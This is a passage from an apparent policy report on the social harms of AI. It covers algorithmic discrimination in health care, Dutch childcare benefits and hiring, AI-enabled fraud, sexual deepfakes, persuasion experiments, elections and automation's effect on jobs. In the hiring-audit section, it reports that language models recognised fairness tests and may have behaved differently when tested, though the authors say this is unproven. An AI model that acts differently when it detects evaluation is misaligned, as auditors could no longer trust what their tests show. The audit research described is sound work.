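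Anthropic's actions in the autumn fit the table fairly well. On 12 September, while METR was still working there, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". By METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Indian Express reported that critics called this contradictory. It may be, but a firm in the situation the table describes can sincerely prefer that everyone be careful and still hurry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. An agreement among some firms weakens the pressure to hurry but doesn't remove it while others, for instance in China, stay outside.

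The table leaves out several reasons a firm might hold back. Real firms deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish its absence. A company with a long lead has time to take some care. Customers may also avoid a product that has hurt people, so a company that hurries can lose sales. Something like this happened with self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the Cruise robotaxi service in 2024, the year after a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Waymo, which was more cautious, kept growing. But those accidents were visible, and everyone knew whose car was involved. Competition does much less for safety when the harm is hard to trace or falls on people who never bought the product, and it does nothing when the first serious accident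 leaves no chance to recover.

### The law that already exists

Although oversight lags behind AI capabilities, existing laws still apply to AI. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or an algorithm made the choice, and using a cloned voice to commit fraud is still fraud. In April 2023, four US agencies responsible for civil rights, consumer finance, employment and fair trading jointly announced that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said that there was no AI exemption from the laws on the books. In the European Union, a revised product liability directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 2026.

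General laws have an advantage over laws written for a specific technology when technology moves fast. A ban on discrimination names no technique, so it doesn't need rewriting when the technique changes, whereas EU lawmakers had to rework the draft AI Act as soon as general-purpose models took off. For many social harms, the quickest way to adapt may be to give existing agencies engineers and money.

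Still, existing law mostly acts after harm has occurred, and it relies on victims knowing what happened. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so victims of a larger harm would not be fully compensated. And none of the laws just mentioned requires a developer to tell anyone what an unreleased model can do, or how soon the next one is coming. For discrimination, fraud and faulty products, the lag is largely in enforcement. At the frontier, the first stage of adaptation is missing, because governments have no means of noticing the changes they would need to respond to.

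## Discrimination and error when decisions are automated

Discrimination by automated systems is the best-documented of the social harms that experts warned about in 2023, so it is a good test of their claim that more capable AI worsens existing social harms. It usually arises when an organisation trains a model on past records to predict something, such as who needs care or who will do a job well. If institutions treated people unequally, the records reflect this, either in the model's inputs or in its *target*, the quantity it learns to predict. The model reproduces the pattern even if its programmers aren't prejudiced, and the organisation applies it to everyone. People who lose out rarely learn why, so they can't contest the decision.

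### When cost stands in for need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the software's inputs, the outcome it was built to predict and its scores, as well as data on the patients' later health.

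The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the proportion of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

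The software did not use race as an input, but it was biased because the manufacturer had trained it to predict medical costs, on the reasonable theory that sicker people cost more. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and competing demands from work, as well as to how doctors treat Black patients and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

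One test of such a score R is whether people with the same score have the same average outcome Y, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The software roughly passed the test for bias when the outcome was cost (at the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients), but it failed badly when the outcome was health. A manufacturer that checked only costs could honestly have reported that its product was unbiased.

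The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions. The patients selected by the second model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the first. This difference matters much less to a hospital that wants to reach its sickest patients than to one that mainly wants to save money.

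### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.

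A model trained this way can reinforce its own errors. Suppose 10% of applications from each of two groups contain an error, and officials check 30% of the first group's applications but only 10% of the second's. They will find errors in 3% of the first group's applications and 1% of the second's. If the authority treats unchecked applications as correct, the model will rate the first group as three times as risky, and officials will check that group even more. Whether this happened in the Netherlands depends on how the authority labelled the applications it had not checked.

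People also brought their own prejudices to the process. WTOP (2022) reported that instructions to tax staff listed nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. The tax authority also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, for which the privacy regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). Being on the blacklist raised a parent's risk score in the benefits system, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

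The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Many appealed without success. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Raad van State, the highest court for such cases, had upheld judgments against the victims.

The authority was slow to correct the problem. It should have removed second nationalities from its database in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It told the regulator that it had stopped using them in the model in October 2018, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says it finished deleting them only by mid-2020. The government resigned in January 2021. The regulator, which had already called the model discriminatory,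 said then that it lacked the staff to finish its own investigation in time to issue a fine, though it did fine the authority in December 2021. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator warned that "very little has changed" in government use of such algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

Software was only partly to blame for this. Officials demanded the repayments and judges upheld them, but the model helped determine which families came under suspicion nationwide. Neither this model nor the American hospital software was close to a frontier model, so discrimination on this scale doesn't require very capable AI.

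### One model at many employers

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, that chance is 50%. If 1,000 people apply to all ten employers, there are 5,000 acceptances either way, but under the shared model 500 people get ten each and the other 500 get none.

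*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed this danger as a hypothesis. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using data from pymetrics. The company has applicants play online games and compares their play with that of an employer's existing staff. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company's models did not recommend 41.8% of the applications, and with about 2,400 applications per position, an employer was unlikely to look at those again.

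Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. If the decisions were independent and each position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 0.02% would get none (0.418^10). The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. Some employers shared the same model, but few applicants were assessed by the same one twice. More often, different models weighed an applicant's stored game results in similar ways.

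It is harder to say how much of this is due to shared software. In a field experiment, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and rejections looked independent across firms. Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the problem comes from centralised screening. But the economists designed their applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Ten recruiters working separately would also tend to reject someone plainly unsuited to the work. Without a measure of applicants' quality, nobody can tell how many of the 4% were good candidates.

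*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges *Picking on the Same Person* with the case of firms that share a ranking and hire in turn. After one firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the second, so the number of people left without a job need not change. This is a good objection to the claim that shared models must increase unemployment, but the question of who gets left out remains. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by the philosophers Creel and Hellman that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair even when a model is accurate overall. When ten recruiters share a model, a single mistake can lose an applicant all ten chances, where a mistake by one independent recruiter would lose them only one.

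The pymetrics data also show how an audit can miss discrimination. Under US guidance, there are grounds to investigate a hiring practice if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. The employer can still defend the practice as necessary for the job. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But when positions were tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. This happened even though the games did not overtly reveal race and the company tried to remove bias from every model.

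### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to read applications. Researchers test such models the way they test human recruiters, by changing only the candidate's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates for real US jobs. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. In Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with real employers, the gap was 1.6 points.

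None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected their models at first. A bias in the other direction is still unequal treatment, and even a one-point gap means 10,000 lost interviews per million applications from the disadvantaged group.

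In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models with 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap between Black and White names on a yes-or-no decision was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

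Their study also shows how hard current models are to audit. When the researchers submitted the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked to pick the purpose of the request from a list, they always picked a fairness test. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore disguised some tests by mixing applications of different quality. Only 2% of the models' unprompted answers then identified a fairness test, and the researchers still detected no racial gap. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

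These results don't show that language models in general are unbiased, because a name is a weak signal of a candidate's demographic group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports much larger effects in six models that anyone can download, when the experimenters varied the wording of the job advert. Assertive, "agentic" language lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. The main cause was an explicit label for the candidate's demographic group, which most real applications lack. Real applications may contain clues stronger than a name but weaker than a label, so neither kind of test shows what happens in practice.

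### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Doctors corrected very little of the bias in patients' scores at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although companies that sell or use these systems often point out that a person makes the final decision. The doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile, with extra information from their records, and decided whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%.

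Evidence from hiring is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates. They also cite Bursell and Roumbanis, who found that human judgments were more discriminatory when informed by algorithmic recommendations. Human review is therefore a poor safeguard against discrimination unless somebody measures what the reviewers change. When a post attracts thousands of applications, reviewers may never open the ones the algorithm rejected.

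### Three years of Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of existing law is a suit against Workday, whose hiring software processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued in 2023, saying he had been rejected 80 to 100 times through its system. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Workday can be a defendant because employers had plausibly delegated to it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent. Otherwise, Mobley would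 have had to pursue each employer separately.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed for other applicants aged 40 or over. They could number in the millions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the bar at this stage is low and the court can reverse the decision after both sides exchange evidence. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people by indirect signs such as gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. In July she refused Workday an early appeal. Workday denies the claims and says its customers control their own hiring and its tools look only at qualifications.

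No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. On 1 June 2026 a judge decided that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The people suing the company over bias may therefore never see the test results.

### What faster progress changes

Progress can reduce this harm. Employers discriminated long before they had software, and a model is easier to examine than a recruiter. In an experiment nobody could run on human recruiters, Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 past applicants through 495 pymetrics models. They found that every applicant would have received at least one recommendation, but that an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. In health care, *Detecting, Characterizing,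 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used data on just 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the hospital software's possible targets. The tests with names also suggest that newer language models no longer have the bias against Black candidates found in GPT-3.5-turbo.

But greater capability doesn't help when a model predicts the wrong thing. A more accurate model of medical costs would reproduce unequal spending more closely, and the hospital would still send its nurses to the wrong patients. More capable AI doesn't necessarily worsen discrimination, however. In both historical cases, the damage depended on what the organisation chose to predict, how many people it applied the model to, and whether anyone could challenge the result.

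Faster AI progress increases the harm from automated decisions by spreading their use. As models get cheaper and more versatile, smaller employers and local agencies can automate decisions that their staff used to make, often with no one qualified to test the system. If their suppliers all build on the same few frontier models, an applicant can also face the same mistakes from different brands of software.

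Evidence also goes out of date because models are replaced quickly. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo would have found a bias against Black candidates, while an audit of GPT-4o-mini, released the following year, would have found a small bias in their favour. An employer that changes models needs a new test, and the test has to measure the right thing. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Bommasani and colleagues note that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's example calculation also appears to pool data from different employers, a practice that hid the gaps at pymetrics.

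## False content, persuasion and fraud

The models that misjudged Dutch parents and American patients were fairly simple. False content depends much more directly on capability, since only more advanced models can turn a typed sentence into a convincing video of a politician. One of the most common fears of 2023 was that false content would make societies lose their shared understanding of reality. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) cited estimates that AI-generated content could soon make up 99% or more of all information on the internet.

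Fears about false content, persuasion and fraud involve at least three mechanisms. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, it may be better than people at changing minds, and it gives everyone a reason to doubt genuine evidence.

### Fraud at a cent an attempt

Take an invented fraud in which a victim loses $500 and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attempt earns $0.50 on average. If it costs $2, mostly for the time of whoever writes to the target, the fraudster loses $1.50 each time and gives up. If it costs $0.01, the fraudster makes $0.49 each time, and a million attempts cost $10,000 and bring in $500,000 from 1,000 victims. In general, fraud pays when

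p × L > c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, L is the victim's loss and c is the cost of an attempt. At $2, this fraud needs more than one success in 250 attempts. At one cent, it needs only one in 50,000. The public could become 40 times harder to fool and the fraud would still make money.

AI reduces the time fraudsters have to spend talking to their targets. A fraudster has to reach people, win their trust and get the money out, and winning trust used to take hours of someone's time for each target. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), investment fraudsters use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations that each look different to the reader. AI helps much less with getting money past a bank, so banks can still stop many frauds at the last step.

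In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That was about 2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*) and about 4% of total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Businesses lost $30 million to scammers posing as executives or suppliers in emails and calls. The much-discussed scam that uses a cloned voice of a relative in distress cost victims about $5 million.

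The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor because many victims never learn that they were talking to a machine. The FBI draws a similar conclusion from the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud of all kinds. But the label could also cover a swindler who advertised an "AI trading robot" and used no AI, so the figure could be too high or too low.

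The annual report's AI figures can't show a trend, because earlier reports had no section on AI. Reported losses to phishing and spoofing, which use fake messages that language models can easily write, rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $215.8 million in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $10.3 million of the 2025 figure. AI may have caused much more of the rise than that, but complaint data can't show how much.

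### Images that harm without fooling anyone

A fake sexual image of a real person humiliates them even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. AI has made such images easy to make. The best counts concern children and come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before.

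The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 (Irish Examiner, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026) to 3,443 in 2025 (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). If the total of images and videos grew by only 14%, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, perhaps because offenders switched to video or because analysts spent their time differently. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos. Video generators improved quickly over those two years, and criminals adopted them without going through the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

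Other figures from the same charity count different things, and journalists often mix them up:

| What the charity counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated videos | 13 (2024) | 3,443 (2025) |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 (2024) | 491 (2025) |
| Reports by children who believe that an image of them is fake | 397 (all of 2025) | 420 (first half of 2026) |

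One report can cover a webpage with many videos. In the first half of 2025, for example, analysts found 1,286 videos on 210 pages, according to The Japan Times. The 491 reports in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) were a small fraction of the 312,030 reports of all kinds that the charity confirmed in 2025. None of these figures measures the number of victims, because some creators make large sets of images of one child, as the charity notes in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

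The last row of the table comes from a helpline that British children can use to get sexual images of themselves taken down. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* explains that the row counts every report in which the child thinks at least some of the imagery is fake, whether or not the imagery is criminal. By the end of June 2026, analysts had confirmed that 268 reports involving suspected fakes contained child sexual abuse material, according to ESCB, a child-safeguarding board. Many children presumably tell nobody, so the true number is likely higher.

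Adult victims of fake sexual images are harder to count. The FBI's AI-related complaints include 1,764 cases of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking, but its totals do not show how many involved such images.

### How well AI changes minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and several other universities had 76,977 British adults chat by text with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

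A model told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Chatting with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Tailoring messages to individuals made very little difference, although the October 2023 paper had warned of mass manipulation of this kind. Giving the model information about the participant's views and background added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Model size had a larger effect, about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in scale, and training for persuasion could have a larger effect still. The researchers took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about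 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from propagandists.

The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims per conversation, and they were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models were persuasive.

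*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, which none of the research above did. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Human persuaders could win prizes, of up to £1,000 for all but the randomly chosen online workers.

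| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
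| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The advantage therefore seems to come from volume, and these results show no sign of superhuman insight into how people think.

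In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Relative to the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, which helps fraudsters as well as politicians. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

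### From a paid chat to a vote

A 10-point shift means that average agreement with one policy statement rose by 10 points on a 100-point scale. It does not mean that 10% of people changed their vote, which depends on many issues besides the one in the chat. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

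Getting enough voters to talk to a chatbot is the larger problem for anyone hoping to swing an election. The researchers paid their participants, who typically chatted for 14 minutes in the 2026 experiments on attitudes. If a campaign got 2% of the electorate to do the same, average agreement across all voters would move by 0.02 × 12.9, or about 0.26 points, that day and by about 0.04 points some months later. An effect that small could matter in a very close race but would rarely matter in others, and the other side would have chatbots as well.

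*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) made a broader version of this argument before most of the experiments existed. It judged fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation to be overblown. On quantity, it argued that the internet already held far more falsehood than anyone could read. What people saw depended on what they wanted to see and what reached them, and extra supply would change neither. On quality, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper says that better production can conflict with a propagandist's other aims, such as looking authentic. On personalisation, the paper argued that generative AI leaves the infrastructure for targeting people largely unchanged, and that most recipients of targeted messages don't pay attention to them.

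Their argument about personalisation has held up well, as has their emphasis on attention. They also thought it unproven that AI would produce more persuasive content. Experiments have now shown that it does in long text conversations, but have not shown this for the posts that people scroll past, which most of the 2023 warnings were about.

Getting people's attention may also be becoming less of an obstacle to persuasion, because people now start conversations with AI themselves. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites an American survey in which one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would reach such voters without having to seek them out.

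### What happened at the elections

Experts had expected 2024 to be "the first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan later reviewed 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the year's major elections, but fact-checkers can only count the fakes they recognise, and Meta had an interest in a low number. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay again concluded that the concerns were overblown on the available evidence.

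A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote. The case shows that a convincing fake released so late need not decide an election, although this race was never close.

Political advertisers used far more AI in the American midterms of November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in 2024. It later raised its estimate to at least $187 million, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Some ads were obvious satire, but others showed candidates doing or saying things they never had. Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn’t Believing* describes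 one in which a congressional candidate in Wisconsin appeared to make contemptuous remarks about voters. Only about a quarter of the 220 ads disclosed the use of AI.

The October figures work out at over $600,000 an ad. Presumably most of that money paid for showing the ads, since making them with AI costs little. This fits the sceptics' view that campaigns still had to buy an audience even though AI had made production nearly free.

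The strategists whom KPBS interviewed thought the AI ads had not moved voters, partly because many were so absurd. More than 90% of the money spent on the ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but the election results are weak evidence of whether the ads worked. Candidates who are already behind may take more risks with their advertising, the president's party usually does badly in midterms, and nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the ads. Still, nothing in the results suggests a large effect. One Republican strategist expects that by 2028 voters will be unable to tell AI ads from others. The ads would then no longer seem absurd, but campaigns would still have to pay to reach voters.

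*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation, detected by OpenAI, that tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, which gave them an existing readership and the benefit of the outlets' reputations. OpenAI says it stopped the operation, and Ahmed gives no evidence that the operation changed opinions.

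Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American institute that studies democracy and law, also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Chatbots may therefore help voters check a rumour but fail to tell them whether a video is real.

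### Doubt about genuine evidence

Fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them, by making real recordings easier to deny. Suppose that 5% of politicians take bribes and that somebody secretly films half of those who do. If convincing fakes exist for only one innocent politician in 1,000, a viewer who sees such a video can be 96% sure that the politician is guilty:

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96

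If forging becomes cheap enough that convincing fakes exist for one innocent politician in 20, the same calculation gives 34%. The numbers are invented, but they show why even a careful viewer who has never been fooled should trust video less as fakes multiply. Corrupt politicians benefit from this loss of trust. Independent evidence of where a recording came from would restore much of its value.

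*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real, but this is a concern rather than a measured effect. The best direct test is a set of five experiments that the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran with over 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but little or none when people had seen it on video. This result was reassuring at the time, but it depended on people trusting video, and the experiments took place before anyone could generate a convincing clip from a line of text.

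Warning people about AI may make this kind of doubt worse. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning regardless of whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the specific falsehood afterwards did. These results raise concerns about public campaigns that tell people to be suspicious of everything.

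### How many people have to be fooled

The harms in this section differ mainly in how many people the perpetrator has to deceive. A fraudster who spends a cent per attempt needs only one victim in 50,000 attempts. A sexual fake of a classmate can do harm even if no one believes it. A political campaign has to sway many voters in the same direction while its opponents work against it. This is probably why AI-related harm already appears often in complaints and helpline calls, while researchers have trouble finding it in election results.

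The evidence supports the 2023 warning about fraud and, most clearly, about sexual imagery, where a new form of abuse grew from a handful of cases to thousands within a year. It also supports the claim that AI can out-argue people, at least in text and with a willing listener. It does not support the prediction that fakes would decide elections. The claim about a shared understanding of reality remains largely untested. A slow loss of trust in genuine evidence would not show up in the result of any single election, so the failure of the more dramatic predictions is weak evidence against such a loss.

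## Jobs, income and the concentration of power

Slow damage is also hard to detect in the labour market. In March 2023, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether people should automate away all jobs. That October, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" warned that a few powerful actors could use AI to entrench inequality. These fears are connected because most people get their income, and much of their political influence, from others needing their work. If AI does the work instead, they could lose some of both.

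### How automation changes the demand for work

Economists who study automation often use a model by Daron Acemoglu (who signed the March letter) and Pascual Restrepo, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over some of the tasks, which reduces the demand for workers. Production also gets cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. Finally, the technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. If every task takes the same time, the hours of human work, relative to the starting point, are

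L = (1 − a + n) × Y

where a is the share of the old tasks that machines take over, n is the amount of new human tasks as a share of the old ones, and Y is output relative to its old level. If AI takes over 30% of tasks and creates none, output has to grow by 43% before people work as many hours as they used to. If it also creates new tasks worth 10%, output has to grow by 25%. When neither happens, employers need less labour, and either pay or employment falls.

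Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. A machine that costs nearly as much as the person it replaces still eliminates the job, but it barely lowers the price of the product, so customers have little reason to buy more.

New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also calculate that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million. These gains do little for workers in shrinking firms if the companies that would hire them have not yet been founded.

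### The same losses over ten years or two

Take a firm of 100 workers that loses four a year to retirement and resignation, and suppose AI removes 20 of its jobs. Over ten years, 40 people leave, the firm replaces 20 of them, and it dismisses nobody. Over two years only eight people leave, so the firm has to dismiss 12. In general, the number of dismissals is

J − q × T (or zero, if that is negative)

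where J is the number of jobs removed, q is the number of people who leave each year and T is the number of years. The firm ends up with 80 workers either way.

Some people lose out in the slow version too. Over the ten years, the firm hires 20 fewer people than it otherwise would have, and many of them would have been young. They never learn which job they missed, but they have time to train for something else.

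Actual turnover is usually much higher than four in 100 a year. About 2% of American employees resign every month, so a typical firm could shed 20% of its jobs within a year by not replacing people who leave. But people mostly resign when they have a better job to go to. If many firms stop hiring at once, fewer people resign, and firms can cut fewer jobs this way when they most need to. If two people a year left the firm in the example instead of four, it would dismiss 16 people.

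Esposito and Zhang get a similar result for a whole economy. In their model, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. These losses depend on their assumption that existing products take time to expand. Without it, automation displaces no hours overall. Both work at micro1, an AI company, and the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the difference between the two cases is so large that speed would probably still matter under fairly different assumptions.

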